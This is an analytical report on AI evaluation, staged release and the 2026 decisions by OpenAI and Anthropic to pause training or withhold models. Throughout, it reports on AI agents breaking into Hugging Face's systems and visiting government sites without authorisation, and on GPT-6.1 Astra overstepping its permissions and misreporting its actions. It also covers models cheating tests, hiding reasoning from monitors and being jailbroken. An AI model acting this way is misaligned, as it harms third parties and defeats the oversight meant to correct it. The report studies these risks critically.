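According to the public August report, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

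If the best estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3 and normally distributed errors, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower this somewhat, but "not yet by a factor of two" still sounds far more certain than the evidence allowed. This could have happened without anyone lying, because a company that would prefer not to reach a threshold can easily settle on the description that keeps it below. An outsider who has seen the same figures has less reason to do so.

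METR published this criticism almost four months after 15 July. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon report on its pace and where it stood relative to its policy. The response was useful but came too late to affect any decision the company made about its models over the summer.

### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones relied on the removed evidence.

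McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and decided how much of it was necessary. A second group of reviewers could read the full version and report whether they agreed with METR, without publishing anything that would help a rival.

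In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can score well on a test of its behaviour because its training taught it to pass such tests. Reviewers of AI risk have to use a lot of judgement, whereas accountants can check a company's books against accepted rules. Cotra argues that standards can't develop if reviewers' judgement stays hidden.

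### Access, money and friendship

Reviewers depend on the goodwill of the companies they review. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know something is expected in return for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. They may soften a report to make sure they are given access again.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, admitted to some of this pressure after they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three trips. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, but said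 that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

Money is a more obvious problem. METR is funded by donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can keep operating if it loses access to a company. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic said the money ought to come from a shared fund or a government, but that no such arrangement existed yet. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests that such an arrangement would help, especially if someone other than the company also chose the evaluator and checked its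 work.

Friendship can influence a reviewer as well. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it for money, but these rules don't cover friendship.

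METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May it called the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it questioned whether the company was still below its own threshold. Both times it also agreed that the risk was low. It may well have been right, and a reviewer who always disagreed would be no more trustworthy. A harder test will come if METR finds a model unfit for release shortly before an important launch.

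### What the law adds

The main argument for legislation is that companies can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed with President Trump in late September 2026, doesn't solve this problem. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the one-page text gives no details on how to carry it out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that ignores it mainly risks its reputation.

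California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, but the disclosure should still help a little, since a company that tested its model alone has to say so.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, whereas METR has no such power at Anthropic. But the Commission can use this power only on models that come to the European market, so it offers little protection against harm from a model that a developer uses only internally.

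Anthropic has lobbied for an American law too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes audits and embedded evaluators among the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Critics objected to a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have replaced much of state law. According to one critic quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a release. If so, a legal duty to admit reviewers would have limited value, because the government could rarely stop a release over what they found.

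### Letting some people in first

Staged access gives a company evidence from real use, which no reviewer can produce. How much a first stage teaches depends on who takes part. In the earlier example, a system with a 12% chance of being unfit could go to a few customers, for whom the limit was 20%, but not to everyone, for whom it was 5%. Suppose that a trial with those customers would expose 80% of unfit systems and never raise a false alarm. If the trial finds nothing, the chance that the system is unfit falls to

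(0.12 × 0.2)/(0.12 × 0.2 + 0.88) ≈ 2.7%,

which is low enough for general release. If the trial would expose only half of unfit systems, the chance falls to about 6.4%, and the company should still wait.

Releasing a model to trusted customers first is safe because they are unlikely to misuse it, but for the same reason the trial reveals little about misuse. It is more useful for finding ordinary faults and for showing how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

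On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra but would at first offer the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers. Access would then expand through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version with stricter safeguards.

The restriction made sense because refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. OpenAI had tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also used filters and watched risky accounts more closely.

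OpenAI based the release on its own tests, which it ran before the first customers had access. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This was encouraging, but OpenAI had built the test around an incident it already knew about, and a model that avoids one kind of cheating may find another.

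OpenAI announced the second stage of access before the first had begun and named no result that would cancel it. It did expect to learn something, since it warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and planned to adjust them, but all of this points towards wider access.

Anthropic had made a similar choice earlier in the year, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Amodei later cited the delay of Mythos as one of the decisions that showed Anthropic's commitment to safety, and Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had come at a substantial cost. A company that gives up sales is probably worried about more than publicity. But the lost sales aren't evidence of what the selected organisations found, or of whether their reports affected Anthropic's later decisions.

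### Delay and foreign rivals

Reviews and staged access both take time, and opponents argue that American companies that wait will lose their lead to China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, makes the unusual counterargument that a longer wait before public release also slows the companies trying to catch up.

Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies' computing power should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. If American companies held their models for six more months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait that much longer for new models to copy, so the gap might stay about the same.

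The argument for holding models back is strongest when all the leading American companies do so. If Anthropic holds a model back and OpenAI releases one that is just as good, followers can copy OpenAI's, and Anthropic loses customers without preventing the copying. The argument is weaker if companies find other ways to prevent copying. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them.

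Delaying a model's public release does not slow work inside the company. Staff can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one, while people outside see only older models and may think that progress has slowed. Embedded evaluators can examine the unreleased models, so they become more useful as delays get longer.

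## Decisions to hold back, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a model shortly before its launch, and Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies said that waiting had significant disadvantages, and each decided for itself how long to wait.

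### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each remaining job before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Astra had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, so this was a separate reason for caution. On 18 August, the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards when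 its attempts pass a test. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved.

The break-in left little room for motivated reasoning because staff couldn't dispute that their agents had entered another company's systems, the way they might dispute the meaning of a test score. The evidence about Astra was only preliminary, and a team that wanted to launch could have asked for more tests before slowing down. OpenAI's written rules required it to slow down anyway, so the threshold probably helped counter the pressure to launch, as intended.

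OpenAI also found that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay.

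OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Many jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and the company moved its safety work to the more secure systems first. The delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities.

Anthropic made the opposite decision in the same week. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that on 14 August the company raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". But Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if staff followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according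 to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Sam Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Both companies could have been right, because their models and safeguards differed.

A pause can also serve a company's own interests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a real effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If continuing without a pause drives away the people who build the models, the benefit of keeping them offsets some of the sales lost by pausing.

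The second pause came in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by visiting government websites without authorisation. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. In November, it said that the pause had covered evaluation as well as training and had significantly hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

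OpenAI set a condition for ending this pause rather than a date, which was an improvement on giving testers one week, as it did for GPT-4o. But it didn't say what result would make it confident, and people who are falling behind a rival may become confident too soon. A better condition would list the tests the new safeguards must pass and name someone outside the training team to judge the results.

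### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The launch was days or weeks away, according to *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report in the Hong Kong newspaper am730. This is the clearest decision to hold back in the period, because OpenAI withheld a particular model close to its launch and said what was wrong with it.

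Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects. It did not reliably stay within its task and permissions, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done. am730 adds that the model had become worse in both respects, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services without the user's approval.

Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect figures from a database and the login fails. A lazy agent would stop at once, but a persistent one would look for another way in, and might go further than the user wanted by using a colleague's password it found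 in a file.

A company that counted only finished tasks could mistake this fault for progress. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks run into an obstacle, and only ten of those obstacles have a permitted way round. A model that gives up at every obstacle finishes 80 tasks. A model that gets past every obstacle finishes all 100, but breaks the rules in ten of them. The best result is 90 finished tasks and ten honest reports of failure, which would look worse than 100 on a chart of finished tasks. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it gave users' approval of an update that made its model more flattering more weight than its testers' unease.

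Inaccurate reports make overstepping more dangerous, because a user who doesn't know that an agent has used somebody's password won't know to change it. In a hypothetical example, a model oversteps in 1% of tasks and conceals 10% of those cases, so users miss a problem in 0.1% of tasks. If the rate of overstepping doubles to 2% and the rate of concealment triples to 30%, users miss a problem in 0.6% of tasks. The two increases multiply, making hidden problems six times as common.

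When OpenAI made this decision, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, so customers already had a strong model and OpenAI lost fairly little by waiting. The company had also just admitted that its agents had visited government websites, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing. However, OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day, and a new model would have been welcome there. In May 2024, because of Google's conference, the company had refused to move the launch of GPT-4o by even two days. It seems to have given safety more weight in 2026, though the circumstances also made caution easier.

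Outside experts approved of the decision but wanted external checks on AI companies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision great news and asked for independent oversight of how companies make these decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes.

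Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody, he said, would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is imperfect because engineers have agreed standards for brakes, whereas probably every AI agent oversteps sometimes, so OpenAI had to decide how often was too often. Baronchelli pointed out that the company had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also warned that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict.

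Barez pointed out that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may raise its scores without fixing the cause of the failures, which will matter when OpenAI tries again. Even without such training, a test becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck and a company tests five of them, at least one will pass about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). OpenAI should therefore keep some tests away from the people who are repairing the model, and use those tests only once.

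### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. According to Scripps News, Anthropic will use the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work, and to set up computing systems that protect its models' weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

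Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. A finished model is harder to hold back than the one Anthropic will train in January, because the company has already paid for the finished model and could start selling it at once. Nobody has yet used the January model or promised it to a customer, so staff have little reason to defend it.

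No incident caused the delay, so it is unclear why Anthropic needed it in November after seeing no need to pause in August. The August standard may have been too low, or the next model may be so much more capable that it needs protections its predecessors did not. The second explanation is reasonable, and it would make this a rare case of a company adding safeguards before its test results showed they were needed.

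Amodei called the delay substantial partly because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI. If the finished model arrived six weeks late, that would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. He still opposes a full pause, which he thinks would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

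Amodei also thinks that caution can benefit a company. He tells new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice, he says, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence. If he is right, better staff and a better reputation make up for some of the revenue lost to a delay, so outsiders can't assume that every delay is purely a sacrifice.

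### What a two-week wait could correct

Anthropic's third measure is a 14-day wait before staff use a newly trained frontier model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work with the model can start immediately. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps AI from speeding up its own development too much and gives people time to study each model.

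A fixed wait could also correct for early excitement, though this is an inference and not the reason Amodei gives. When a new model arrives, staff try it on problems the old one couldn't solve. They see its successes on the first day, while its rarer faults take longer to appear. Suppose again that a tester has a 2% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day. The chance of having found it is about 25% after 14 days, 70% after 60 and 84% after 90. A fixed wait gives people time to find more faults to weigh against their first impressions, and their enthusiasm can't shorten it.

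But the wait can improve a decision only if somebody makes one at the end. If staff can use the model from day 15 without further approval, they may spend the two weeks planning what to do with it and end up more committed than when they began. It would be better to require a short review on day 14, where reviewers see the faults testers have found and can choose to wait longer.

Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software blog, points out that Amodei did not say anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of who used the model. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could fix this fairly easily by looking up when each project first used the model.

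### Staff who were more alarmed than their executives

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

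The employees had two technical worries. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at passing them by cheating. The second was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people watching, and researchers have relied on reading that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. If the employees are right, passing a safety test becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe as models become more dangerous.

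Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

This suggests that the people who build a system are not always the most optimistic about it. One reason is that excitement about what a model can do is different from confidence that it is safe. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Employees who fear the next models are just as impressed by them. In the rule for release decisions,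 greater ability can raise B, the loss from releasing an unfit system, so the people most impressed by a model have good reason to be the most careful.

How much people worry about a system also depends on what they see at work. Roger Boisjoly knew the shuttle's seals better than the managers who overruled him, and he was more frightened than they were. Researchers who read what a model did in a test may worry about details that are left out of the summary an executive reads. Executives also have to answer to investors for a missed launch. The builders most likely to be too optimistic may therefore be those who have promised a date rather than those who work most closely with the model.

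Employees who are alarmed by the risks may keep building anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September, thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed that no one else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first, according to CTech, a technology news site. People who reason this way go ahead because of what they expect their rivals to do, not because they are optimistic about the model, so correcting their estimate of its risk would change little.

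Mills's report doesn't show how common the alarm is. Worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, and some of her sources worked outside the two companies. Employees may also exaggerate the power of the systems they work on. But employees can use unreleased models that outsiders can't. The companies could find out how common the alarm is by surveying all their staff anonymously before each release.

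### Doubts about the delays

Critics have long suspected that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarises their argument that warnings raise a company's valuation and invite regulation that favours the largest firms. Axios was unconvinced, because the dozens of insiders its reporters had talked to sounded increasingly frightened in private.

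Tech Trenches makes a more specific case against Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. Anthropic had also already told investors, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights. Meanwhile, it released its products on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

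The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The smooth run of product launches weakens the claim that the delay was a sacrifice, because a company that has just released three models can hold back the next one with fairly little loss, as OpenAI could with GPT-6.1 Astra. But that is also a sensible time to be cautious, and according to Amodei, Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months through the earlier delay to Mythos, from February to June.

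Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the essay may not have been the cause. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors could also have read about the delay in October. When Mills reported the employees' fears on 24 November, the shares fell below their initial offering price, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, so news of danger evidently doesn't always raise the price.

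Tech Trenches also notes that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. In the autumn that would have been hard to avoid, because the blog lists four such events between September and November (the two launches, the prospectus and the flotation). Of the 91 days in those months, 70 fell within 11 days of at least one event, so an essay published on a random day would have had a 77% chance of looking just as well timed.

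Others object to what the companies want from government. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that Amodei's proposals would let the leading laboratories write the rules and give officials a power that nobody had made safe. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, said the warnings were "becoming a panic". If he is right, the companies are holding back systems that are fit for release, a mistake that is less noticeable than releasing an unfit one.

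Not all rivals have followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which supports Anthropic's claim that waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage and explains why the companies want common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI complained that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors meet similar standards. Companies could want common rules out of sincere fear, commercial interest or both, so their support for such rules doesn't establish their motive.

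### Held back from the public but used inside

Employees at both companies have discussed whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop outsiders from misusing them, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in involved models that OpenAI had not released. A model that exceeds its permissions may do more damage inside a laboratory, where it can work on the company's own code and help build its successor.

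Refusing to release a model and restricting its internal use reduce different risks. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers. The pauses in August and September applied to OpenAI's own research, where the break-in had started. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has since added a system called Control Room, which lets staff follow and quickly stop the jobs that models are running inside the company.

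Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it never intends to sell, including the stronger "Model 2" in its August risk report, so not every unreleased model has been held back. A release committee might never consider such a model, even if it is more dangerous than the ones customers use. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and wants the government to be able to block either step. That would bring these models under review, but only if the rules define "internal use" broadly enough to include experiments.

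### Critics who want longer delays

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. The delay does not stop research, so Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and start from a better position in January.

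The 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's model because it applies to each new system. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. They come from a model of a process nobody has yet observed, so the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any single number.

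Lifland estimates how much later the danger will arrive, while Amodei's six weeks are meant to give Anthropic time to protect its weights and improve its model. Engineers can do six weeks of useful security work even if the danger arrives only three days later. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much work remains. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

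Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delays. Anthropic tries to stay among the leaders so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also encourages them to race. If even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, getting others to copy them isn't worth speeding up the race.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said of the August pause that no fixed length is right and that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard. Axios cautioned that there was no guarantee they would. Freedman expected the length of any pause to depend on market pressure and on how hard a company finds it to verify that its model is aligned.
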